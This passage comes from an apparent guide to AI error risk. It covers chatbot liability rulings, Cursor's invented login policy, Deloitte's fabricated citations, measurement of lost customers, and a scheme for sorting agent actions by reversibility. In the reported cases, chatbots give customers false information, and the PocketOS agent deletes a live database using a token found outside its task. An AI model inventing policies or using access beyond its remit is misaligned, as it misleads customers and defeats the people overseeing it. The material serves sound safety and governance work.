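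Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

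The tribunal awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. The financial harm could therefore be compensated. Air Canada could have settled the claim a year earlier, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but it offered a C$200 coupon instead. Lawyers were still discussing the case in 2026.

One such discussion, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), compares it with a 12 May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had told a user that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. According to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, the clinic switched the chatbot off as soon as it received a complaint, then added an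 instruction and a keyword filter to stop the false answers. It refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the error happened again.

The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from correct material. The court held the clinic liable despite the quick repair, which it cited as proof that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it. It prohibited the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach. As the lawyer Marian Klingebiel points out in *Liability for AI* (2026), a company can be liable under this ruling even if it programmed the chatbot correctly.

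A warning label may not help either. In June 2026 another German court held Google responsible for false claims in its AI search summaries. ASIS International reports that the court thought a disclaimer telling users to check the information was not enough, and that Google said it would appeal. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) support the ruling as the kind of accountability AI needs.

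A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a chatbot that described a nonexistent university campus and generated a promise to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court held in January 2026 that the promise didn't bind the provider, and that a provider isn't liable for an error unless it was at fault. But the defendant had developed a general chatbot, and the question was about a university. An airline that answers questions about its own fares has far more control over whether the answer is right.

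None of these rulings settles the law. Moffatt's case was a small claim, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026, but noted that California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

It is also unclear whether a company is bound by a promise that a customer talks its chatbot into making. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, the principle that someone who seems entitled to act for a company can bind it. Its example, from a social media post, is a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to give him an 80 per cent discount. The company cancelled the order. The customer would find it harder than Moffatt to show that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and the Hamm court expressly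 left open whether leading questions would change its decision.

Honouring a chatbot's promise may be cheaper than disputing it. Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* describes a Canadian dealer that bought back a car at the price its chatbot had offered. An organisation can estimate the direct loss fairly well by multiplying the number of people who relied on a false answer by the average amount each lost. Estimating how many customers the organisation also lost is much harder.

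### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025 the coding assistant Cursor began logging users out when they switched devices. When one user asked customer support why, an AI system replied under the name "Sam" and cited a policy that didn't exist. According to eWeek, the reply said that each subscription covered one device as "a core security feature".

The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, some users said they were cancelling, and cofounder Michael Truell acknowledged the error on Reddit. Neither Fortune nor CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports how many users cancelled. Posts are a poor substitute for that figure, because people who announce a cancellation may not follow through, and most who cancel don't post about it.

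A count of cancellations alone wouldn't show how much trust Cursor lost. Some users may have left because of the logouts, which needed a software repair. Others may have left because they needed several devices and believed the policy, which Cursor could have corrected. Others objected to the lack of transparency, which Cursor needed to address by labeling its support emails honestly.

### Deloitte's refund and its government contracts

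Deloitte reviewed the computer system that applies automatic penalties in Australia's welfare system. Fortune (2025) reports that the review, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that didn't exist and contained a made-up quote from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the press. A consultancy's report isn't a public-facing system, but this case is useful because Deloitte's client, the Australian government, publishes how many contracts it awards.

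Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department that commissioned the review said the substance of the review still stood. In a letter to the government, Deloitte (2025) wrote that the department had agreed to let it use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code, which is a different task from finding academic references.

The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) shows what happened to the number of consultancy contracts.

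| Supplier | Contracts, July 2024 to June 2025 | Contracts, July to December 2025 | Half-year as a share of the full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 94 | 26 | 28% |
| EY | 91 | 24 | 26% |
| KPMG | 125 | 67 | 54% |
| All suppliers | 3,397 | 1,584 | 47% |

At its earlier pace, Deloitte would have won about 47 contracts in the half-year, but it won 26. The faulty report may not explain the drop, because EY, which had nothing to do with the report, did slightly worse. If Deloitte had followed the pattern for all suppliers, it would have won 44 contracts, 18 more than it did. Using KPMG's pattern instead gives a shortfall of 24, and using EY's gives none.

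Anyone who picks the comparison after seeing the figures can therefore get almost any answer. The half-year also began before the errors were public, and the value of government work for the four largest consultancies had already fallen by 51 per cent over the previous three years. The figures don't establish whether Deloitte lost contracts because of the errors.

Deloitte's total revenue is even less informative. Deloitte Australia (2026) reports revenue of A$2.55 billion for the year to May 2026, which it calls an "8.5% turnaround" from an 8.3 per cent decline. That implies growth of about 0.2 per cent. In 2024–25 it won federal government consultancy contracts worth A$47.1 million, less than 2 per cent of its revenue, so losing a quarter of that work would not have visibly changed the total.

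The most serious consequence might have been exclusion from government work. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers and asking other departments about their concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

A suspension unrelated to AI shows how long such an exclusion can last. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) records that the government suspended McNair yellowSquares, a market research company, in August 2024 over incidents that an independent report blamed on one employee. The government lifted the suspension in September 2025, after McNair had dismissed the employee and introduced spot checks and GPS tracking, and its managing director had resigned. McNair became eligible again after just over a year, but it could not recover the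 contracts it might have won during the suspension.

### Apologies, and whom people forgive

In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had 319 people take part in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave people another reason to trust it. Each method could restore trust if the robot used it when asking people to follow it again, but none worked when used immediately after the mistake.

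If this holds for support chats, the broadband provider should apologize on the day it finds the error and again when a customer next asks a question. But following a robot out of a virtual building is very different from renewing a broadband contract, and the experiment can't show whether the restored trust would last for months. An apology also doesn't repay what a customer has lost. Air Canada offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, which covered less than a third of the loss, and Moffatt didn't accept it.

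Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people forgive machines less readily than humans. In five experiments, people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business students would do. Those who had first seen the model at work, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

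In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) report eight experiments on how people judge a brand after learning that its company caused harm. Participants judged the brand less harshly if an algorithm had made the error than if a person had, because they held the algorithm less responsible. They were harsher when the algorithm seemed more human or when its task involved interacting with people.

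Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would use the machine again, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured what people thought of the company behind it. Both results can hold for the same customer, who might stay with a broadband provider but refuse to use its chatbot. A support bot with a human name, such as Sam, seems likely to do badly on both measures.

The Hamm court rejected the clinic's claim that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. It asserted, without citing a study, that many consumers trust chatbots more than people because they see machines as less error-prone. That may well be true of customers who haven't yet caught the chatbot in an error, but the forecasting experiments suggest that they will lose that confidence once they do.

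### Why share prices say little about lasting trust

Share prices give a quick estimate of the harm from an incident. Economists compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) applies this method to data breaches. Prices fell significantly on the day of the announcement and a little further the next day, by around half a per cent in total. The effect then shrank until the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance.

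This is consistent with a short drop followed by a recovery, but it doesn't prove one. Share prices move by far more than half a per cent in an ordinary month, so a small permanent loss would soon be impossible to detect. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which may hardly change even if many customers trust the company less but have nowhere else to go. The method works only for listed companies, which excludes councils, government portals and private companies such as Cursor's maker.

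### Measuring who leaves and who comes back

The broadband provider can get a better estimate from its own records by comparing the 3,000 customers who received the wrong answer with 3,000 who asked about moving house shortly before the fault and received the right one. Using an ordinary sample of customers for the comparison would overstate the harm, because people who are moving house are more likely to leave the provider anyway.

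| Month after the chat | Left after the wrong answer | Left after the right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Second | 104 | 60 | 44 |
| Third | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| Fourth | 57 | 59 | −2 |

Chance can easily produce a difference of ten, so the rate of departures is back to normal by the third month. The provider has still lost 138 extra customers. If each would have brought in another £240 of profit, the loss is about £33,000, or £11 for each wrong answer. An approver who costs £1 per answer and catches 60 per cent of errors would be worth paying to check every answer only if more than about 15 per cent were wrong. Checking the chatbot's list of fees once would cost far less and could have prevented all 3,000 errors.

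The provider should count both groups again after 12 months, including anyone who has returned. If the first group is still 138 customers smaller, the provider should treat the loss as permanent. If the gap has closed to 40, most of the loss was temporary. The period should cover at least one full contract term, because an angry customer whose contract runs until March can't leave in October.

Departures are too rare to show the harm from a small error. If only 100 customers had received the wrong answer, the provider would expect about five departures in the first month instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. Complaints arrive sooner and in larger numbers. The provider can count complaints about wrong information per 1,000 chats and expect the rate to return to its earlier level within 90 days. A low rate is reassuring only if departures are also normal, because customers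 who have left stop complaining.

The share of chats in which customers ask for a human shows whether they still trust the chatbot itself. Suppose this share was 12 per cent before the error and is 20 per cent afterwards. With 10,000 chats a month and a cost of £4 for each one an employee takes over, the increase costs £3,200 a month. The provider might expect the share to fall below 13 per cent within 60 days. It has to keep the button for reaching an employee equally easy to find throughout, or changes in the share will reflect the button's design as well as customers' trust. If the share stays high, some customers may have learned to check an answer that could cost them £80, and the provider shouldn't discourage this until the chatbot states fees correctly.

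## Sorting an AI system's actions by whether they can be undone

A company can't estimate leaks, outages, intrusions and lost customers in detail for every action its agent can take. It can save a lot of work by first sorting the actions by whether anyone could undo them, and then making careful estimates for those that nobody could. The sorting takes five steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call and every permission it holds, including permissions it could gain from passwords, keys and tokens stored where it can read them.
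2. For each action, write down everything a successful call changes, including who learns something from it.
3. Name the saved copy of the earlier state, the person or system entitled to restore it, and the undo window.
4. Give the action the worst class that applies to any of its effects.
5. Treat the action as irreversible if any of this is unknown.

### Finding every action

An agent can often do more than you would expect from its list of tools. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted the live database with a token from a file unrelated to its task. Whoever lists an agent's possible actions therefore has to search the files and settings it can read for credentials, and write down what each one permits. If the agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer, the list has to include everything its user account can do there.

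Searching for destructive tools by names like "delete" misses many of them. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to other software. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for destructive tools in the source code of 1,000 projects from the official MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if any call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They first used a program that picked out tools by their verbs, descriptions and similar clues. When they listed every tool in 40 of the projects, they found that the program had missed 83 per cent of the destructive ones. Someone therefore has to read the description of every tool, and preferably its code.

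The list of actions should also include the agent's replies. A support chatbot usually answers customers without using a tool, because the software around it displays the text the model produces. A list of tools alone would therefore have left out the chatbot reply that led Air Canada to lose the case Jake Moffatt brought against it.

### Recording what a call changes and who can change it back

The same tool can have harmless and harmful uses. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for particular kinds of call. Each rule has to describe a safe call precisely, because a call with no alarming words can still be unsafe. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can trigger a function that changes something. A call that matches no rule keeps the stricter class.

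Waghmare and Sufi's classes assume that the call does what the agent requested. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe what can happen when the outcome of the call is unclear. For example, an agent pays an invoice and the payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays again. If the agent instead issues a refund whenever a confirmation is missing, it may refund a payment that never went through. A company whose payment tool sometimes times out should list a double payment as a separate effect.

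For the third step, the entry "backed up nightly" covers only the first of the three requirements for exact restoration, a full record of the prior state. A more useful entry would be "copied nightly and kept for 14 days; either of two database administrators can restore it, but neither works on Sundays".

Treating unknown actions as irreversible can lead to many approval requests. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of tools with 25 popular open-source applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs with a destructive tool, the tool could run without approval under the default settings. If every application asked the user before running any tool that its maker hadn't marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4 per cent. But the share of pairs with an approval request would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent for tools that their search had flagged but that proved not to be destructive. The fifth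 step works best as a temporary rule that gives the company a reason to finish sorting.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how much autonomy an agent should have in each.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify someone |
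| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state, at a bounded cost that one can know beforehand | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask before each action |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

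R1 corresponds to restorable, R2 to compensable and R4 to irreversible. R3 covers cases like PocketOS, where the data still existed but only the hosting company could recover it. A person can still authorise an R4 action, and by default the software that Waghmare and Sufi released requests approval in the same way for R2, R3 and R4.

An organisation can move an action to a lower class if it documents the reason. For example, it can make a file edit restorable by saving a copy first, as long as the software confirms that the copy exists before each edit. If the copy fails, the original class applies again. Waghmare and Sufi do not allow organisations to move disclosures to a lower class.

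*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, and grades the classes by consequence as well as reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) uses a score between 0 and 1 instead of classes. More classes allow finer distinctions, but reviewers already disagree a good deal when there are five, and each added class gives them another boundary to disagree about.

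### How far to trust ready-made labels

An organisation that uses common tools can start from Waghmare and Sufi's published registry, which has draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It puts 62.1 per cent of the tools in R0 and 21.5 per cent in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are in R4.

Anthropic used its model Claude to label 998,481 calls that its customers' agents made to tools. About 8,000 of them, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be quite different for a support agent that writes to customers all day.

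Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from AI, and the only completed human check has serious limits. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools, but handled 139 of them by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Two tools were left unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
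|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The two sets of labels match for 51 per cent of the sample. This understates the agreement across the registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only some of the others. If the sampled tools are typical of their classes, about three-quarters of all the labels would match. That figure would not show how many labels are correct, because AI helped to produce both sets.

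The registry's labels mostly matched the review's for tools that change nothing (R0) and tools that do permanent damage (R4), but rarely for the classes in between. The match was worst for R1, where Sufi changed 30 labels, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Errors in R1 labels are the most dangerous, because the suggested policy lets an agent make R1 changes without asking. In their recovery experiments, Waghmare and Sufi also found a condition missing from one R1 label. An organisation could reasonably use the R0 and R4 labels as a first draft, but it should accept an R1 label only after restoring the earlier state with its own backups and permissions.

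Many of the differences came from unsettled questions, such as who may perform the recovery, whether outsiders might see the change and whether to count possible failures. If an employee can restore a record but the agent can't, the action is R1 when judged by the employee's permissions and R3 when judged by the agent's. Two reviewers should settle such questions before they compare ratings. Other differences came from mistakes, as when the AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option for naming an output file.

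Yao and colleagues provide more independent evidence, although for a simpler question. They had two AI models from different companies separately judge whether tools were destructive, and the models agreed on 89 per cent of them. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. The models' joint answer matched theirs for 51 of the 56 tools the people were sure about, and was stricter in all five mismatches. This suggests AI can do a first pass that finds most destructive tools and raises a few false alarms, but 56 tools are too few to show how often it would miss one.

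### What tool makers' hints leave out

Makers of MCP tools can attach hints to them, for example that a tool only reads data or that its changes are destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into classes and compared these with their own labels. The class from the hints differed from the label for 118 tools. It was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33.

Most of the stricter results come from the translation, which puts a tool in R4 if it changes something and may affect outside systems. The lenient results are more worrying because ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible had hints describing them as read-only. A company that relied on the hints would have let its agent use those tools freely. Some of those ten labels may be wrong. None of the hints mentions compensation, so the translation could never assign R2.

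Makers often leave the hints out. In a random sample of 195 working servers, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8 per cent of 2,766 tools had none. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 26 per cent had none in a census of 98,291 tools, but 45 per cent of those tools came from one publisher that fills in every hint. Excluding that publisher, 47 per cent had no hints. Only 12.9 per cent of all the tools in the census had a usable hint about whether their changes were destructive, because most of the others with that hint were marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless.

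The protocol's maintainers warn on their blog that a server can label a tool read-only in its hints and delete files anyway, and they recommend relying on fixed technical controls for safety (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source hosts and found that in 39 of them, the destructive hint made no difference to whether an ordinary call needed approval.

### Eight actions of a retailer's support agent

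An invented retailer of household goods wants to sort eight actions of its support agent. It judges recovery by the agent's own permissions.

| Action | What the retailer can do about a mistake | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | R0 |
| Change a delivery address before dispatch | The agent writes the old address back, until the warehouse prints the label | R1 |
| Refund £50 | The retailer asks for the money back, and otherwise accepts the loss | R2 |
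| Refund £2,000 | An employee tries to recover the money, perhaps through a court | R3 |
| Email one customer | The agent sends a correction, but can't withdraw the first email | R4 |
| Email 400,000 customers | The same | R4 |
| Delete an account | A database administrator can restore it for 30 days | R3 |
| Post a public status notice | An employee removes or corrects it, after people have read it | R4 |

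Looking up an order changes nothing, but the agent could then send the details to the wrong person. Model Context Protocol makes this point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on the other tools the agent has. The retailer can leave the lookup in R0 as long as it counts possible disclosure as a risk of every action that sends something.

The address change is restorable only if the order system keeps the old address. Once the courier has the label, redirecting the parcel may cost a fee, which makes the action compensable. If a stranger has opened the parcel, the action could no longer be even compensable. Reviewers could also disagree about the automatic confirmation email to the customer. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications and judge only the change itself. A stricter reviewer would say that the action is no longer restorable because an outsider has seen the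 new address.

A £50 refund is in R2 because the retailer has decided that it can write off up to £100 if a customer doesn't return the money. Above that, an employee has to pursue the customer, and nobody can predict how much effort that will take. A £2,000 refund could arguably be in R2 as well, differing only in severity, because the most the retailer can lose is also known and R2 depends on what the retailer is willing to accept. If the retailer does use a £100 limit, it should also limit the daily total, or the agent could give away £2,000 in 40 refunds of £50 without leaving R2.

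Reviewers from finance might put both refunds in R4. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies moving funds as irreversible, and *Task-State Governance* does the same for completed financial settlements. That seems right for a wire transfer to a stranger who then disappears. But a retailer usually knows who received the refund and can ask for it back, so R2 is defensible for small amounts.

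The email to one customer is in R4 because it deliberately delivers content to an outsider. *Task-State Governance* is more lenient and treats a mistaken notification as compensable if a cancellation message follows. But the recipient may already have acted on the first message. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier responds to an offer that the sender later withdraws, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier has done. A customer who reads that her parcel won't arrive before a birthday may buy another present before the correction reaches her.

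Emailing 400,000 customers is in the same class as emailing one, even though a mistake in the larger mailing can do far more harm. In April 2026 an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used an AI tool to write a program for sending a marketing email. The program put 1,000 customers in each message and showed every recipient the others' addresses. CNA's *Nearly 100,000 Bee Cheng Hiang customers' email addresses exposed* puts the total at 95,364 customers. The employee had sent a test email but checked only the activity logs, not the email itself.

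Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission blamed the employee's prompt, which had not asked the tool to hide the addresses, and said the tool had not malfunctioned. It also found that nobody had reviewed the employee's work, according to The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*. The company stopped the mailing, corrected the program, told the affected customers and now has at least two employees check every bulk email. The commission found no evidence of further misuse. This incident shows why the second step includes identifying who learns something from a call, because an entry that read "sends the newsletter" would have missed the disclosure.

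Deleting an account is in R3 because the agent can't restore it. If the retailer let the agent restore accounts, a reviewer might propose R1 for the first 30 days, but the customer can't log in while the account is missing and may notice, and Waghmare and Sufi put effects on access and availability in R3. After 30 days the deletion is irreversible, so putting it in R3 also assumes that someone will discover a mistake in time. If the retailer can't ensure that, R4 is the safer class.

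The status notice belongs in R4, although a mistake in it may do very little harm. A correction on the same page will reach many of the same readers, which is the strongest argument for a milder class, but it won't reach those who looked once, read that the website was down for the day and bought their kettle elsewhere.

### Why the class needs reach and severity beside it

If every intended message to an outsider is irreversible, so is every reply from the retailer's chatbot. Under the suggested policy, an employee would have to approve each one, even "We close at six", which would leave little point in having a chatbot. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance, but that wouldn't solve this problem, because a chatbot's replies are clearly intended.

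Replies stay in R4 rather than moving to R2 because the worst effect determines the class. A correction can fix a wrong closing time but not a reply that gives a stranger someone's home address, and the agent can send both in the same chat window. The retailer should keep the R4 label, since it correctly indicates that repairs afterwards won't help much, and add columns for reach and severity. Reach is the number of people one mistake can affect, and severity is how much it harms each of them.

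| Message, all R4 | Reach | Average harm to each person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply with the wrong closing time | 1 | £5 for a wasted trip | £5 |
| Chat reply that gives a stranger a customer's address | 1 | Possibly grave, with no reliable price | Not a sum of money |
| Status notice that wrongly reports the website down | 20,000 readers | £1 | £20,000 |
| Email with the wrong deadline for returns | 400,000 | 50p | £200,000 |

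With the wholesaler's error rate and approver, a £1 approval was worthwhile only if an average error cost more than about £333. The wrong closing time costs far less than that and the mass email far more, even though both are irreversible. The two chat replies have the same class and reach, so they differ only in severity.

An action's reach can matter more than its reversibility. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm an agent does when an attacker has tricked it, based on reversibility, how far the effect spreads, and whether the action involves special privileges. On its scale, irreversibly deleting a local file is level 3. Creating a calendar event is reversible but can reach level 4 if it involves someone outside the organisation, and sharing a file is level 5.

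A chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, as the broadband provider's did, so the reach of a single reply understates the risk. The retailer should instead enter the number of customers likely to receive the wrong answer before someone stops it. If 200 people a day ask about closing times and nobody checks the answers for a week, the reach is 1,400 and the harm is £7,000 instead of £5.

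## Redesigning actions so that mistakes can be undone

The retailer can change the class of many of its agent's actions, because those classes depend on how its software carries out the actions. It can change the software so that the permanent step happens later, a copy survives, or one mistake affects fewer people. Every such change has a drawback and can fail.

### Postponing the permanent part

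Software can delete a record in two stages. The agent's delete command only marks the record with a date, and the software then hides it from customers and staff. A separate job erases the record after a waiting period, which is 30 days for the retailer's accounts. Until then, an administrator can restore an account by removing the mark.

The extra storage costs little, but every search and mailing list has to leave out the marked records. If a developer forgets this for one mailing list, people whose accounts no longer exist will get marketing emails. A customer may also be unable to register again because her old record still uses her email address. The method gives no protection if the agent can run the erasing job itself or shorten the waiting period.

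When an agent only drafts a message, the message doesn't become permanent until somebody else sends it. This takes up the time of the retailer's employees and makes customers wait longer. Drafting works as a safeguard only if the agent has no function for sending and the draft is private. An agent that saves a draft web page at a public preview address has already published it.

With delayed sending, the agent sends the message, but the mail software holds it for, say, ten minutes so that an employee can cancel it. This saves the employee from approving every message. The delay only helps if someone checks the queue, and a message can become wrong while it waits. For example, an email reporting that the website is down may go out after the site has recovered. Delayed sending also doesn't suit live chat, where customers won't wait ten minutes for a reply.

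After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request. With that delay, PocketOS could probably have restored its own volume. But an administrator still has to receive the emailed link to restore a volume, and the delay doesn't protect against the deletion of tables inside one. Customers may still have an outage if their service loses access to the data as soon as the agent orders the deletion.

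### How long the undo window should be

An undo window helps only with errors that someone discovers before it closes. Suppose discovery is equally likely at any moment and takes m hours on average. The share of errors that someone discovers within a window of w hours is then

1 − e^(−w/m)

If errors take 8 hours to discover on average, only 12 per cent are found within a 1-hour undo window, compared with 95 per cent within 24 hours and 99.8 per cent within 48 hours.

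The window has to be long enough to undo an error as well as discover it. If staff need four hours to undo an error, a 24-hour window leaves 20 hours to discover it, and the share falls to 92 per cent. The formula also ignores nights and weekends. A 24-hour window that opens at six on Friday evening may close before anyone returns to work.

Some errors also stay hidden much longer than average. If a tenth of the retailer's errors appear only when an accountant closes the books at the end of the month, and staff find the rest in 8 hours on average, a 24-hour window covers only about 86 per cent of errors. Discovery times are therefore worth measuring separately for each kind of action.

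The right length for the window depends mostly on whom it inconveniences. Keeping a marked record for another month uses a little of the retailer's storage, so the window can be many times longer than the average time it takes to discover a mistake. Holding an email delays it for every recipient, so the window has to be short, and the retailer needs another way to find mistakes quickly.

### Keeping a copy out of the agent's reach

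The software can save the old version of a record before changing it. For example, before the retailer's agent edits a price, the software stores the old price, the time and the agent's name, confirms the save, and then makes the change. Saving a single price takes almost no resources, but saving a whole database takes a great deal. Restoring the old price may leave copies of the wrong one elsewhere, such as in search results, and restoring a larger backup can erase later work.

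The saved copy has to survive any failure of the agent. According to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), systems that make agents' actions reversible usually keep the recovery record inside the program that wrote it. The researchers tested one agent framework that kept its sessions and recovery records in a single process, and it lost every session in which they caused a fault. A retailer that keeps its undo records this way could lose them when its agent crashes, which is when it is most likely to need them.

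Backups also need to be kept out of reach of the agent's permissions. PocketOS lost access to both its data and its recent backups because one token could delete the volume that held them. The retailer can avoid this by making backups from a separate account and giving the agent's account no permission to change or delete them. Keeping the backups with a different provider also protects them from an error in the first provider's systems.

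Keeping backups under separate credentials adds a second storage bill and usually slows recovery, because someone has to find those credentials and copy the data back. The protection fails if the credentials are in a file the agent can read. Separate backups also don't protect against unnoticed corruption, and each additional copy of customer data can leak.

### Reaching fewer people at first

None of these methods can retrieve an email that customers have read, but the retailer can send its email to 4,000 customers first and to the other 396,000 after a hold. The email with the wrong returns deadline cost 50p per recipient, or £200,000 in total. If someone notices the mistake during the hold, the retailer loses only £2,000.

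The table uses the same average discovery time of 8 hours.

| Hold after the first 4,000 | Chance of stopping the rest | Average loss from a wrong email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | £200,000 |
| 1 hour | 12% | About £177,000 |
| 24 hours | 95% | About £12,000 |
| 48 hours | 99.8% | About £2,500 |

If one mailing in 100 contains such a mistake, a 24-hour hold saves about £1,880 per mailing on average. The hold is worthwhile unless the delay loses more than that in sales, as it might for a one-day offer. A second day saves only another £94, so it probably isn't worth the wait for most mailings.

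The first batch has to be large enough that a mistake is likely to draw a complaint. If one recipient in 1,000 writes in about a mistake, a batch of 4,000 produces four complaints on average, with a 2 per cent chance of none. A batch of 400 would produce none about two-thirds of the time. The retailer must also read the complaints during the hold, including at weekends.

A random batch can miss mistakes that affect only a few people. If the email is wrong for one customer in 10,000, perhaps those with an unusual kind of account, about two-thirds of random batches of 4,000 will include none of the affected customers. The retailer should therefore include some customers of every kind in the first batch. It can release a new version of its website in the same way, by showing it to 1 per cent of visitors first.

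Sending 400,000 emails in stages reduces the harm from a mistake, but the first 4,000 still can't be unsent, so the action remains irreversible. If the email discloses someone's home address, 4,000 strangers have it instead of 400,000, which may be no better for that person.

When actions happen one at a time, a limit on their amount or rate can keep mistakes small enough to undo. The wholesaler's agent deleted 400 accounts in a night, and an employee could restore only 50 a day. If the delete function allowed only 50 deletions a day, the employee could repair even the worst night within one working day. The limit has to cover all agents together, since ten agents with a limit of 50 each could still delete 500 accounts a day. It also blocks legitimate work on busy days, so someone will raise it, for instance to handle returns after Christmas, and may forget to lower it again.

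### Compensating transactions

Many tasks involve several companies, and no single piece of software can restore all their records. Suppose a travel site's agent books a hotel, a flight and a train for a customer. A database would normally handle three linked changes as one transaction, locking the records until all three succeed or all are undone. But the travel site can't lock the hotel's and airline's records while its agent tries to buy the train ticket.

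Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem designed the saga pattern in 1987 for transactions that run too long to hold locks throughout. Each step takes effect as soon as it succeeds. If a later step fails, the system runs offsetting steps for those already completed.

| Step | Booking | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel | Cancel free of charge |
| 2 | Flight | Cancel for £40 |
| 3 | Train, £80 | None, because the ticket is non-refundable |

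If the train is full, the software cancels the flight and then the hotel. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The customer loses £40 but isn't left with a flight and hotel that are useless without the train.

The order of the steps matters a good deal. Suppose each booking fails one time in 20. If the agent buys the train ticket first, then the flight and then the hotel, the customer loses an average of about £9.20 per attempted trip, because either later failure wastes the £80 ticket. With the train last, the average loss is about £1.80. Putting the irreversible step last has little downside, although the train is slightly more likely to sell out in the meantime. If the hotel were non-refundable too, only one of the two could be booked last, and the customer would risk losing the money spent on the other.

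Putting a step last also doesn't protect against an error discovered after the whole trip is booked. Compensation can fail too, because the hotel's booking system may be down or its free cancellation period may have ended. Other people can see the intermediate states, so someone who wanted the last hotel room may have booked elsewhere by the time the agent cancels.

### Two systems for AI agents

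In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensations in advance. An AI agent may choose its steps as it goes, and it can lose track of what it has already done. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) addresses this by keeping a record, outside the language model, of every completed action, its compensation and the dependencies between actions. In the paper's travel example, the record includes the booking references and cancellation deadlines that the software needs to cancel bookings.

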